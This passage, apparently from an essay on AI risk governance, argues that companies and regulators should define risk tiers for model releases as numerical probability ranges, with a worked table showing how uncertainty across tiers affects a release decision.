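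The objection is much weaker as an argument against numbers. A company that releases a model because the risk is "low" has also decided how much risk other people should bear. With a number, those people can at least see the decision and object to it. Companies may avoid numbers partly because few executives would want to announce an acceptable probability of killing 1,000 people.

### Numerical ranges as a compromise

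A company or regulator that isn't ready to publish single estimates could keep its tiers and give each one a numerical range. Koessler and colleagues call such scales "semi-quantitative". For a stated outcome, "very low" might mean a probability of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, and "low" 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the company could release a model rated "very low" but would have to add safeguards to one rated "low".

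Defining each risk tier as a range of probabilities takes little more work than using undefined words. Assessors still choose from a short list, and they don't have to defend the difference between 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 30,000. Outsiders can check whether the evidence fits the tier, and a company can't move a model from "low" to "very low" without making a claim about the probability of harm.

But a tier can hide uncertainty that crosses its edges. The median in the worked example falls in "very low", although the model fails on both the average and the 90th percentile. The panel could show this by giving the chance that the risk falls in each tier:

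| Yearly risk | Chance that the risk is in this tier |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 29 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 ("very low") | 43 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 ("low") | 24 percent |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 4 percent |

"Very low" is the most likely tier, but the model still fails if the framework requires 90 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, because the probabilities in the first two rows add up to only 72 percent.

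A panel that can't fill in such a table because its members agree only on a wide range should publish that range instead of choosing a tier. The framework would also have to specify what happens then, for instance by requiring the company to treat the risk as being at the top of the range until it has better evidence.
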